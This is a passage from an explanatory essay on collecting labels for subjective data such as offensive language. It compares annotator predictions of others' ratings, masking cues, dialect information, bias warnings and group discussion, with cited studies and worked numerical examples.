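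Offering money for accurate predictions made no notable difference to the results. Participants may already have been giving their best guesses, or they may have had no better information to draw on when paid to try harder. This is convenient for a labelling project, because the organisers need the true figure to work out the bonus. To pay Joan correctly, they would have to ask a large sample of Canadians about the post, and predictions are supposed to avoid that expense.

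### Why the predictions were too moderate

The predictions were closer together than the judgements, but also biased towards the middle of the scale. Jakobsen and colleagues attribute this to exaggerated ideas about the other party. Psychologists had already found that people on both sides of the American abortion debate overestimated how far apart liberals and conservatives were. Even people who took no side in a racially charged case made this mistake, and they were especially likely to exaggerate the views of conservatives.

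An invented example shows how such errors can produce moderate predictions. Suppose 85% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans call a statement an argument. In a population with equal numbers of each, the correct prediction is 75%. A Democrat who knows the Democratic figure but thinks the Republican one is 45% will predict 65%. A Republican who knows the Republican figure but overestimates the Democratic one by the same 20 points would put it at 105%. That is impossible, so the Republican guesses 95% and predicts 80%. The two predictions average 72.5%, which is closer to 50% than the correct answer is, because there was less room to overestimate than to underestimate.

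In this example the party gap has reversed, with Republicans now predicting more yes answers than Democrats. But people also tend to assume that others share their own opinion, a mistake known as the false consensus effect. If this added 7 points to the Democrat's prediction and took 8 from the Republican's, both would predict 72%. They would then agree, although each had made two mistakes and neither prediction was correct.

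The experiments do not show whether errors cancelled out in this way, but they show that a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 between parties can occur alongside a larger error that both parties share.

### How many annotators each method needs

Averaging does not remove an error that annotators share, so a shared error matters more as the number of annotators grows. Predictions vary less than judgements, so a few give a stable average. But with enough annotators from a representative pool, the average judgement comes closer than the average prediction to the population's true average.

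Jakobsen and colleagues measured this trade-off by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the data. The average of annotators' predictions was closer to the population average than the average of their own judgements only when an item had fewer than 19 annotations. When the annotators came mostly from one side, predictions could stay more accurate up to about 40 annotations per item.

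These thresholds follow from a simple formula. If judgements have no shared error, the expected squared errors of the two averages are

judgements: variance of judgements / n

predictions: shared error² + variance of predictions / n

where n is the number of annotations. Suppose judgements have a standard deviation of 0.40, predictions have half that, and the shared error is 0.08. These values are invented, but they produce a threshold close to the published one. The table gives the typical error, which is the square root of the expected squared error:

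| Annotations per item | Error of average judgement | Error of average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 19 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Judgements from a one-sided pool also share an error, because adding more Democrats does not add the Republicans' view. If that error were 0.06, the threshold in this example would rise from 19 to about 43. If it were larger than the predictions' shared error of 0.08, predictions would be better with any number of annotators.

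Most offensive-language projects use three to five annotators per item, well below these thresholds, and many recruit from skewed pools such as Mechanical Turk. Predictions therefore look most useful under the conditions in which most datasets are made.

However, this comparison leaves out cost. Each annotator gives a judgement and then a prediction, so five annotators answer ten questions. If both questions took equally long, the organisers could have bought ten judgements for the same price. In the table, ten judgements have an error of 0.13 and five predictions have an error of 0.12, so predictions have almost no advantage at equal cost. Their advantage would be larger with a one-sided pool, where more judgements of the same kind help less.

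### Savings in a task with ambiguous images

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Efficient Elicitation Approaches to Estimate Collective Crowd Answers*, Chung, Song and colleagues (2019) measured time as well as accuracy. They asked 1,960 crowdworkers how positive or negative the emotions were in photographs of ambiguous faces. They wanted to estimate how a large group's answers would be distributed, using as few workers as possible.

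Workers gave either their own answers or those they expected from other workers, using one of four formats: choosing the best label, ticking all plausible labels, ranking the plausible labels, or dividing 100 tokens among the labels. The researchers compared the results with a reference distribution from a large number of answers. Their distance measure accounts for the order of the labels, so mistaking a negative expression for a neutral one counts as a smaller error than mistaking it for a positive one.

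Asking workers to tick every label they thought others would choose worked best. It needed 40% fewer workers and 21.4% less working time to match the accuracy of the usual method, in which each worker chooses one label from their own point of view. Each answer must therefore have taken about 31% longer, so the saving in money would be closer to 20% than 40%.

Thinking about other people helped only in this format. Workers who divided 100 tokens among the labels took longer, and their estimates were less accurate because they put too much weight on a few labels. Any method that asks annotators for percentages may have the same problem, because people may have a good sense of which answers are plausible without knowing how common each one is.

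Chung and colleagues expect their findings to apply mainly where people disagree because the material is ambiguous. Someone looking at an unclear facial expression can often see two possible emotions and tick both. When the disagreement is about values, an annotator may find it hard to imagine why anyone would object to, for example, an insult aimed at a politician, and asking her to predict other people's ratings will not tell her why they object.

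### When agreement loses information

Predictions can disagree less without the labels being any better. If every annotator predicted that half the population would object to every post, the parties would agree completely and the dataset would be useless. Real predictions are more informative, but their bias towards the middle has the same effect to a lesser degree, because it brings the predicted ratings of harmless and blatantly offensive posts closer together.

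Whether overly moderate predictions change a post's label depends partly on the project's cut-off. *Personas with Attitudes*, for example, uses a cut-off of 2.5 on a five-point scale whose middle is 3. A post with a true average of 2.3 should count as harmless, but overly moderate predictions could raise its average to 2.6 and change its label. A cut-off at the middle of the scale would be safer, because this shared error moves averages towards the middle but not past it.

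Accurate predictions can also be unsuitable for a project's purpose. Suppose 70% of immigrants and 25% of everyone else find the council post offensive, and immigrants make up a tenth of the population. The correct prediction for the whole population is 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 25%, or 29.5%. Annotators who knew this figure would agree that most people don't find the post offensive, and the label would not show that most immigrants do. Majority voting has the same problem, but when annotators predict other people's ratings, even an immigrant annotator would report the majority's view.

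Researchers sometimes want more disagreement. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) describes prompting annotators to draw on their own experience when they rate harm, whereas predicting ratings directs their attention to other people. Agreement was lower with the prompts (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.066) than without them (0.111). The average entropy of the ratings rose from 1.88 to 2.05 bits, with an increase for 20 of the 30 items (p = 0.011). The maximum is 2.32 bits, which would mean that all five points on the scale were equally common.

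The paper treats the increased disagreement as a success because the procedure is meant to collect different valid readings, and acknowledges that it would be a failure in prescriptive annotation. But random answers would also lower alpha and raise entropy. To distinguish new points of view from noise, the researchers would have to ask the same annotators again and check whether their ratings stayed the same. If disagreement fell, they would have to compare the annotators' predictions with the actual opinions of the population in question.

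A project that collects both judgements and predictions can use them together. Chung and colleagues mention an older technique, Bayesian Truth Serum, that compares the two to find a correct answer. In a simplified form, it chooses the answer that is more common than people predicted. Suppose a post contains a coded insult that only 30% of annotators recognise. Those annotators call the post hateful and, knowing that the code is obscure, predict that 30% of people will do the same. The others don't notice the insult and predict 5%. The average prediction is 12.5%, but 30% actually called the post hateful, so the technique selects "hateful" even though most annotators chose otherwise.

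This works because the minority knows something the others do not. It is less helpful for Carla and Joan because they both understand the post. Comparing their judgements with their predictions can show that a view is more common than people thought, but not that it is right.

### What the experiments leave open

Jakobsen and colleagues used only a few statements, chosen because they had shown bias. With so many participants, the results for these statements are precise, but they don't establish how the method would perform on thousands of others. It could do worse on statements the parties already agree on. If 80% of each party would say yes, but each believes that only 50% of the other would, everyone would predict 65% overall. The predictions would then be 15 points too low, although the original answers had no bias.

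The experiments also did not include offensive language. Annotators may be able to tell from a political statement which party will like it, since most Americans have some idea of what each party thinks. They may know less about how people who have been targets of racist abuse react to a particular joke. Wanting to appear tolerant could also influence judgements of abuse. It might influence predictions less, since annotators can predict that others will tolerate a slur without tolerating it themselves, but the argument task provides no evidence on this.

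The researchers also say that the method does not suit cases where the annotators' relevant characteristics are unknown. Organisers who know that party membership divides their annotators can ask about a population with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. But Carla and Joan disagree because of a value that no demographic form records. If nobody has identified that value as the cause, the organisers cannot describe a population balanced on it, or check whether their annotators neglect one side when making predictions.

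### Predicting another group's reaction

Researchers studying offensive language have mostly asked annotators to predict the ratings of a particular group rather than the whole population. They use the term "vicarious offence" for an annotator's estimate of how offensive members of another group would find a post. Joan might predict that immigrants would find the council post highly offensive and still say that it does not offend her.

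The best-known dataset of this kind contains YouTube comments about American politics. Annotators said whether each comment offended them, then predicted how offensive people with other political beliefs would find it. Because the annotators included Democrats, Republicans and independents, the researchers could compare these predictions with each group's own reactions. Republicans were the worst at predicting other groups' reactions, and their own reactions were the hardest for other groups to predict. The groups' own reactions differed more on comments about abortion or guns.

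Republicans' ratings are hard to predict, which fits the older finding that people exaggerate conservatives' views most. If few Republicans sign up as annotators, the organisers have to rely on vicarious labels for this group, even though these can be the least reliable.

A simple accuracy figure can make vicarious predictions look better than they are. Suppose a Democrat labels 100 comments and predicts the majority verdict among Republicans on each. Republicans find 30 of the comments offensive. The possible results, all invented, might be:

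| Method | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always predict "not offensive" | 70 |
| Copy the Democrat's own label | 74 |
| Use the Democrat's prediction | 76 |

The Democrat's predictions were 76% accurate, but they were correct on only two more comments than the Democrat's own labels were. A fair test of vicarious annotation would report this gain separately for comments on which the two parties disagree, since annotators' own labels already predict the other party's labels on the rest.

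Later work on vicarious offence compares how closely annotators agree within their own political group and with other groups, both in their own reactions and in their predictions. It also scores the quality of individual annotators with CrowdTruth, which relies on how far they agree with others. These measures can show that Democrats share an idea of what offends Republicans, but not whether that idea is correct. An annotator who knows the other side unusually well might receive a low quality score for contradicting a popular stereotype.

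### Errors that run in the opposite direction

People sometimes underestimate the differences between groups. Mittal, Fa-Kaji and colleagues (2024), in *How Angry Are You About Societal Inequity?*, found that people underestimate how angry minority groups are about inequality and overestimate how angry majority groups are, so the predicted gap is smaller than the real one. Organisers could correct for exaggerated differences by moving every group's predicted rating towards the average, but this would make an underestimated gap even smaller.

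These results concern emotions about inequality in society, and reactions to individual posts may differ. If the pattern carries over, white annotators asked how Black readers would react to a racist post would give ratings that are too low. Moving those ratings towards the average would then make the error worse, even though the same correction suits predictions about Republicans.

One way to locate such errors is to split the question in two. Wang and colleagues first asked language models to estimate, to the nearest tenth, what fraction of a broad pool of annotators would find a post offensive. The models then had to say whether a particular group would find it more offensive than the pool, less offensive or about the same. The researchers told the models never to infer an opinion from an identity, and that "about the same" is the correct answer whenever the group reads the post much as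 the pool does.

Human annotators could answer the same two questions. Suppose they correctly estimate that 30% of the population objects to the council post but say that immigrants would react like everyone else, when 70% of immigrants object. The organisers could discover this error by asking a few dozen immigrants about a sample of the posts, and could then decide whether to keep using predictions or recruit immigrants to label the rest.

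## Hiding cues, warning against bias and discussing cases

When Joan predicts how other Canadians would rate the council post, she is no longer judging whether it offends her. Some organisers still ask annotators for their own judgement but change the conditions in which they give it. They hide details that might bring a belief to mind, add information that might correct one, warn annotators about their own leanings, or let them discuss disputed items.

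### Hiding the name of a party

Suppose the thread about the town council also mentioned which party runs it. Annotators who support that party might find "This lot couldn't run a bath" harsher than its opponents would. The party's name would then be a cue, a detail that brings a belief to mind and so changes the label. The organisers could mask the name by replacing it with an X, so that both groups would have to judge the comment from the rest of the text.

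Party names influence people who classify political texts. In a 2018 Austrian study by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, coders who read the same sentence were more likely to say it supported immigration if it was attributed to a left-wing party, and to say it opposed immigration if it was attributed to a right-wing populist one. *Whose truth is it anyway?* (van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues, 2025) tested whether hiding party names removes this effect, in closely matched experiments with about 2,000 people in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States.

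Participants read four sentences, each about a party's position on an issue such as tax or immigration. They answered that the party was in favour, was against or took no stance, or that they didn't know. The researchers randomly assigned them to see either the party's name or an X in its place, and either clear or underspecified sentences. One clear sentence was "Republicans say immigration should be made more difficult". Its underspecified counterpart was "Republicans say many immigrants are crossing our borders", which mentions no policy. The researchers also calculated each participant's ideological distance from the party on a left-right scale from 0 to 10.

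Masking ought to remove some kinds of disagreement and leave others alone. Van der Velden and colleagues distinguish them by whether a text has one correct reading and whether the annotators agree:

| | Annotators agree | Annotators disagree |
|---|---|---|
| One correct reading | Valid agreement | Error or bias |
| Several defensible readings | Possible sample bias | Valid disagreement |

Annotators can mislabel the council post through unsystematic error, such as pressing the wrong key, or through systematic bias, as when supporters of the council's party rate it more harshly than its opponents do. When one annotator takes "where they came from" to mean foreign countries and another takes it to mean previous jobs, their disagreement is valid if the text allows both readings. If all five annotators had supported the governing party, they might have agreed only because nobody with another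 view took part, which is sample bias.

Somebody still has to decide whether a text has one correct reading, because that decision affects which answers count as errors. Under the experiment's strict definition, the only correct answer for an underspecified sentence is "no stance". Under a more lenient definition, which the researchers added after registering their plan, "in favour" and "against" also count as correct for three of the four issues. A participant who infers from a vague sentence about the tax system that the Democrats want higher taxes is therefore wrong under the strict definition but right under the lenient one.

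### What masking changed

Masking did not reduce the effect of ideological distance in either country, but distance had almost no effect on whether people identified a party's position correctly. The one borderline result, in the Netherlands, was a coefficient of 0.002, or 2 percentage points over ten points of distance. The experiment therefore can't show whether masking reduces a strong political bias.

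Distance had a slightly larger but inconsistent effect on underspecified sentences. It changed the Dutch results by about 10 percentage points under the strict definition and the American results by about 5 points under the lenient one. To test whether masking works where bias is possible, researchers would need to compare the effect of distance on underspecified sentences alone, with and without the party's name.

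An exploratory analysis found a different, modest benefit of hiding the name. Participants read a stance into 80% of the underspecified sentences when the name was hidden, compared with 85% when it was visible. Most of these inferences must therefore come from something other than the name. The wording is a likely source, because participants mostly answered "against", and someone who says that the tax system must change seems to be against the present one regardless of who they are.

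For immigration, by contrast, masking did not make correct answers more likely, and it made participants more likely to read a stance into the sentence. Yet the masked sentence about immigrants crossing the border was the only underspecified one that participants usually recognised as expressing no stance. These two results are hard to reconcile, and both come from unplanned analyses.

Hiding names also removes information that may be useful. Anyone familiar with the Republican Party can make a reasonable guess about why it mentions the number of immigrants. Van der Velden and colleagues therefore distinguish research on what an author is saying, which needs one consistent reading, from research on how an audience understands it. Research on audiences should show annotators what the audience would see, including the name.

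Masking is even more limited for offensive language because the cue is often part of what annotators have to judge. Organisers can hide a writer's username or a councillor's party without losing much, but if they replaced "Muslims" with an X in an abusive post, annotators could not tell whether the post attacked a religious group.

### Telling annotators about the writer's dialect

Some cues are impossible to hide because they lie in the way a text is written. In African-American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) report in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second a score below 10%. A classifier they trained on the Davidson tweets flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African-American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those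 in English more typical of white users.

The researchers tried adding information instead of removing it. They collected labels for 1,351 tweets from Mechanical Turk workers, with five workers per tweet in each of three conditions. One group saw only the tweet. The second also saw its estimated dialect, with instructions to treat dialect as a hint about the writer's race. The third received encouragement to think about the writer's likely race. No worker took part in more than one condition. These are the results for the tweets in African-American English, where the average score counts "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0:

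| Information given | "Offensive to you": yes | Average score | "Offensive to anyone": yes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 0.33 | 42.5% | 0.55 |
| Dialect | 23.2% | 0.30 | 33.1% | 0.44 |
| Likely race | 18.0% | 0.25 | 30.1% | 0.44 |

Information about dialect and information about race both significantly lowered annotators' ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone, but only the information about race significantly lowered their ratings of whether it offended them personally. Knowing the dialect seems to have changed how they expected other readers to react more than it changed their own reactions.

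The texts were the same in all three conditions, so the lower ratings must come from how annotators read them. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reasonably cites the experiment as evidence that part of the bias against the dialect arises in annotation. The experiment does not show whether the new labels are more accurate. The researchers had chosen tweets from every toxicity category, so some of the tweets in African-American English were probably real abuse. If annotators had only learned that ordinary swearing is harmless in the dialect, their ratings should have fallen for friendly tweets and stayed the same for insults. An equal fall for both would suggest that they had become reluctant to criticise Black writers at all.

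Sap and colleagues raise a similar concern. People who don't want to seem prejudiced may change their answers when somebody mentions race, and about three-quarters of the workers were white. The information about dialect can also be wrong. The researchers estimated dialect from word use, and their estimates had a correlation of only 0.21 with writers' self-reported race in another set of tweets.

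The experiment also does not show that annotators disagreed less. Agreement over the whole study was moderate for "offensive to anyone" (a kappa of 0.48) and lower for "offensive to you" (0.30), but the researchers did not report it separately for each condition. If every annotator becomes more lenient by the same amount, the average falls but the differences between them remain. To find out whether the information counteracts a belief, researchers would have to measure attitudes first and check whether the strictest annotators changed most.

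It therefore makes sense to hide a party's name if the name has no bearing on whether a post is offensive, and to add information about the writer if the label depends on it and annotators would otherwise have to guess, as with reclaimed slurs. The label for the council post, for example, could depend on whether the writer is an immigrant councillor mocking their own critics. If the organisers hid that fact to prevent bias, they would create a new disagreement about what the post means.

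### Reminders and personal prompts

Organisers can also leave the text unchanged and warn annotators that their opinions may influence the label. In *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju looked for this influence by comparing crowdworkers' opinions on particular topics with their judgements of whether texts on those topics were biased. A supporter of gun control, for instance, might accept "guns make homes more dangerous" as neutral, while an opponent might call it propaganda.

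*Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments* (2019), by the same researchers, examines remedies including general reminders and personalised prompts about a worker's own bias. A general reminder tells everyone to watch out for personal opinions. It is easy to give, but Joan may not realise that her view of free speech affects her labels, or may think the warning is for other people. A personalised prompt uses her answers to an attitude scale or her past labels. It could tell her that she supports the right to insult politicians and should take particular care with posts about them.

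The personal version gives Joan something definite to correct, but she still doesn't know how much to correct it. Suppose that under the written standard she should flag 30 of 100 posts about politicians, and she flags 20. After the prompt she might flag 30, or she might flag 40 to be safe, which would be an equally large error in the opposite direction. Even if she flags 30, they could be the wrong ones.

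As with predictions, higher agreement would not prove that such warnings work, because annotators afraid of looking biased might choose "neutral" or "unsure" for everything controversial. A better test is whether the relation between annotators' opinions and their labels weakens. In the gun example, if the warnings work, supporters and opponents of gun control should give more similar labels to the same statement and still distinguish loaded statements from plain ones.

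Warning annotators against bias treats their opinions as something to correct. This suits prescriptive annotation, but a descriptive project measures those opinions, so a prompt telling annotators to distrust their own reactions would interfere with the measurement.

### Wording, layout and order

The wording of a question can affect labels as much as the remedies do. In the dialect experiment, annotators who received no extra information said that 26.9% of the tweets in African-American English offended them and that 42.5% could offend anyone. This difference of 15.6 percentage points comes from the wording alone and is larger than the effect of mentioning race on either question. The two questions measure different things, since the second resembles a prediction of other people's ratings. But a dataset's users may see only the word "offensive" beside each tweet, without knowing which question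 the annotators answered.

The answer format can affect agreement too. The six annotators of anti-autistic language in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* tried several formats and agreed most when they only had to decide whether a sentence was anti-autistic. Choosing the more prejudiced of two sentences took about twice as long and produced the lowest agreement between pairs of annotators. This is surprising, because people can agree on a comparison without sharing a threshold. Carla and Joan could rank two posts alike even if Joan considered neither offensive. But the difficulty of judging two sentences at once may have outweighed this advantage.

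Default answers can make agreement look higher than it is. In *Directed Social Regard*, Friedman, Wheelock and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to score the attitudes that a text expresses towards people and topics, using sliders that ran from −1 to 1 and started at "Not Present", which counts as 0. An annotator who considers a phrase neutral therefore records the same score as one who forgets to move the slider, and if two annotators forget, their scores agree perfectly. Requiring a click before annotators can continue would at least show which of them chose 0 and which forgot to answer.

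The order of the items is harder to make neutral. Xu and Jurgens list it among the causes of disagreement that lie in the task. Joan might find the council post mild after reading ten death threats but nasty after ten recipes. If everyone reads the items in the same order, any such effect pushes all the annotators in the same direction and can even raise their agreement. Shuffling the items separately for each annotator prevents this shared error and would make the average label more accurate, but it may lower agreement because the council post then follows threats for some people and recipes for others.

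### Which disagreements discussion settles

In the procedures described so far, annotators work alone. In a discussion, they can learn that they overlooked a word, understood the question differently or had no good reason for their answer. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018), 316 Mechanical Turk workers judged and discussed two kinds of text. They had no formal definition for deciding whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic, but had written definitions for deciding whether sentences stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place.

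The procedure had four stages, each starting an hour after the last:

1. Workers labelled ten texts alone and highlighted the words that supported their answers.
2. The system put them into groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two, and they explained their labels in a text chat.
3. They discussed the case again, and each of them then privately chose a final label or "irresolvable".
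4. They saw one another's final answers and said why the group had or hadn't agreed.

Several features of the procedure reduced the pressure to conform. Workers used pseudonyms, could call a case irresolvable, and did not see the others' final answers before giving their own. Workers with few disputed cases received other texts to label, so nobody could avoid work by guessing the popular answer at the start.

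The payment may have had the opposite effect. The researchers offered an extra 50 cents for each case in which all members of a group chose the expert's answer, but eventually paid it whenever a group agreed on either label. A worker who was sure of being right but could not persuade the others would earn nothing extra by holding out.

Because some workers dropped out, the researchers analysed 206 groups with two people against one and 102 with one against one. They counted a case as resolved only if everyone in the group ended with the same one of the two original labels. The table converts their main results into probabilities for a group that would otherwise have a 50% chance of resolving its case, a figure assumed for illustration.

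| Difference between groups | Change in log-odds | Chance of resolving the case |
|---|---|---|
| All members, instead of none, say the answer depends on personal taste | −2.16 | 10% |
| All members, instead of none, point to contradictory evidence in the text | −1.48 | 19% |
| All members, instead of none, point to a fuzzy definition | −1.45 | 19% |
| Members write equal amounts, instead of one writing almost nothing | −1.49 | 18% |
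| Two against one, instead of one against one | −0.67 | 34% |

Workers attributed most of the remaining disagreements to taste, unclear definitions or conflicting evidence. One worker wrote, "I think it depends on how people view sarcasm." Other groups settled their cases, for example by rereading the definition of having lived somewhere or by pointing to a detail that someone had missed. This suggests that discussion would help the annotator who misread the council post more than it would help Carla and Joan.

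However, workers gave these reasons after the discussion. People who have argued for half an hour without success may conclude that the question is a matter of taste simply because they failed to agree. Workers' opinions about the causes did change during the study. Before discussing the sentences about people and places, 49% expected missing context to cause disagreement, but only 24% named it afterwards.

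The kind of task made no significant difference. After accounting for the other factors, disagreements about sarcasm were, if anything, slightly more likely to end in agreement than those about where somebody had lived. Schaekermann and colleagues also conclude that discussion can make answers more accurate, but accuracy requires a correct answer to compare with, which exists for the question of where someone died but not for Carla and Joan's disagreement about free speech.

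### Turning discussions into better rules

Discussion takes a lot of time, so it makes sense to use it only where it can help. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, distinguish two reasons why a rating may be uncertain. One is ambiguity, where each annotator is unsure, as when nobody knows who "this lot" are, and the other is disagreement, where annotators give different ratings even though they may all be confident. Chen and Zhang measured both in a first round, then added context to the ambiguous items and had people deliberate about the disputed ones, which produced new guidelines for rating them.

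They tried this on the toxicity of online comments and on the similarity of word pairs:

| | Toxicity | Word similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity of the 10% most ambiguous items, after adding context | −25.7% | −21.4% |
| Disagreement on the 10% most disputed items, after adding guidelines | −11.2% | −22.2% |
| Disagreement on all items, after adding context to all of them | +3.54% | +2.06% |

The new guidelines reduced disagreement about toxicity only half as much as they reduced disagreement about word similarity. Values plausibly explain this, since few people have strong feelings about whether two words mean the same thing. Adding context to every item slightly increased disagreement, perhaps because people who had been unsure now formed firm but different opinions. If Carla and Joan learned that the councillors were immigrants, both might understand the post better but disagree about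 it more.

Some of the improvement on the most disputed items would probably have happened anyway. Items reach the top 10% partly through accidental errors, which are unlikely to recur in the next round. Separating this effect from that of the guidelines requires a comparison with annotators who rate the same items again without new guidelines. The benefit for the whole dataset is also uncertain. Chen and Zhang found in a simulation that fitting the remedy to each item reduced ambiguity and disagreement among the most uncertain items, but the reduction was not statistically significant once they included the items that had received no remedy.

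In a current project, Friedman and colleagues hired four annotators for eight weeks, at about 20 hours a week, and held regular group sessions with them throughout the labelling. In these sessions, annotators and researchers refined the definitions and worked through borderline cases. They had to agree, for instance, on when a text opposes a person and when it presents that person as a cause of harm. Between sessions, the annotators independently scored phrases in social media posts and news comments.

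The final Krippendorff's alpha was 0.91 for whether the writer opposes or supports someone, 0.71 for whether the writer presents them as harmful or helpful, and 0.73 for whether they appear as victims or as people receiving help. These values are high for such material, but the researchers calculated them after removing scores that conflicted with the instructions. They had also reviewed the phrases on which annotators differed most and removed some of those scores as likely mistakes.

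Filtering of this kind can raise agreement considerably. Suppose two annotators classify 100 phrases as positive or negative, each using both labels equally often, and disagree on ten. Their kappa is 0.80. If the organisers remove eight of the ten disputed phrases as mistakes, kappa rises to about 0.96, although neither annotator has changed their mind. Some of the scores removed in the real project were surely slips, such as moving a slider the wrong way, but a sincere minority view could look the same.

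It is also unclear how much the sessions contributed to the agreement that remained. The researchers had selected annotators who could explain their reasoning clearly, and four such people might have largely agreed after reading good instructions on their own. Measuring the sessions' effect would require a second team that used the same final definitions but held no meetings.

It is also unclear how much discussion raised agreement in the study of anti-autistic language. Its six annotators discussed their disagreements after each round, and agreement rose from −0.3 (worse than chance) in the first round to a moderate level. But over the same period, the researchers changed the labels and definitions and used new sentences in each round, and any of these changes could have raised agreement. After discussing the task, the annotators wanted simpler labels, so the discussions may have helped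 mainly by improving the instructions.

### Persuasion or pressure

People can also agree after a discussion because they want to avoid conflict, please the researchers or finish early. The anti-autistic language study provides some evidence of this. In groups, the annotators felt less confident calling a sentence "not ableist" (not prejudiced against disabled people) and preferred to call it "unrelated". Half of them had individually labelled certain sentences as ableist but not specifically anti-autistic. In groups, they labelled these sentences only as "explicitly anti-autistic". They may have heard better arguments, but they may also have felt safer choosing the stricter label in front of colleagues.

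At other times, the same annotators seem to have learned something. They first considered it only implicitly prejudiced to describe autistic children's responses as "atypical", but changed the label to explicitly prejudiced after discussing the idea that there is one normal kind of brain. They also asked for a way to correct their earlier labels, which people who had merely given in would have little reason to want. In a descriptive project, even sincere persuasion is a problem, because the final label no longer shows how an ordinary reader reacts to the word.

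Requiring a unanimous decision makes it more likely that annotators will feel pressure to agree. Schaekermann and colleagues cite research by Nemeth in which jurors who had to reach a unanimous verdict had more conflict, changed their assessments more often and reported more confidence in the result. An annotator's confidence after a discussion is therefore poor evidence that the group found the right answer.

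In the experiment on sarcasm and places, lone dissenters did not simply surrender to the majority, since groups of two against one resolved fewer cases than pairs did. But three people would find it harder to agree even without any social pressure. Suppose each person changes sides with probability *s*, regardless of what the others do:

pair: 2 × *s* × (1 − *s*)

two against one: *s* × (1 − *s*)² + *s*² × (1 − *s*) = *s* × (1 − *s*)

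A pair agrees if exactly one person switches, and a group of three agrees if only the dissenter switches or only the other two do. Groups of three therefore agree half as often as pairs, whatever the value of *s*. If pairs resolved 50% of their cases, groups of three would resolve 25%, but the table's estimate is 34%. Majority pressure could explain the difference, but so could chance, because the 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 49% includes 25%.

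Groups agreed more often when one member wrote much more than another, but this finding is ambiguous in the same way. A well-informed member may have explained the case to the others, or a talkative one may have kept writing until they gave in.

Agreement measured after a discussion is also not comparable with ordinary inter-annotator agreement. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are informative because annotators reach their labels separately. Once three people have agreed on an answer together, their labels contain little more information than one label would. Organisers should therefore keep the labels from before the discussion and calculate agreement from those. To test whether the discussion had a lasting effect, they can ask the same people to label new items alone a week later. Annotators who gave in without understanding the argument will probably label the new items as they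 would have before the discussion.

Having many groups discuss the same item is another way to separate persuasion from pressure. Schaekermann and colleagues did this with their ten most ambiguous texts for each task, using up to 16 groups per text. Suppose 16 groups of three discuss the council post, and eight of them begin with a majority who find it offensive. If nearly all the groups end up calling it offensive, the arguments for that label probably convinced people. If every group instead adopts its initial majority's view, eight groups will call the post offensive and eight will not, so agreement between groups will be no better than chance even though each group is unanimous.
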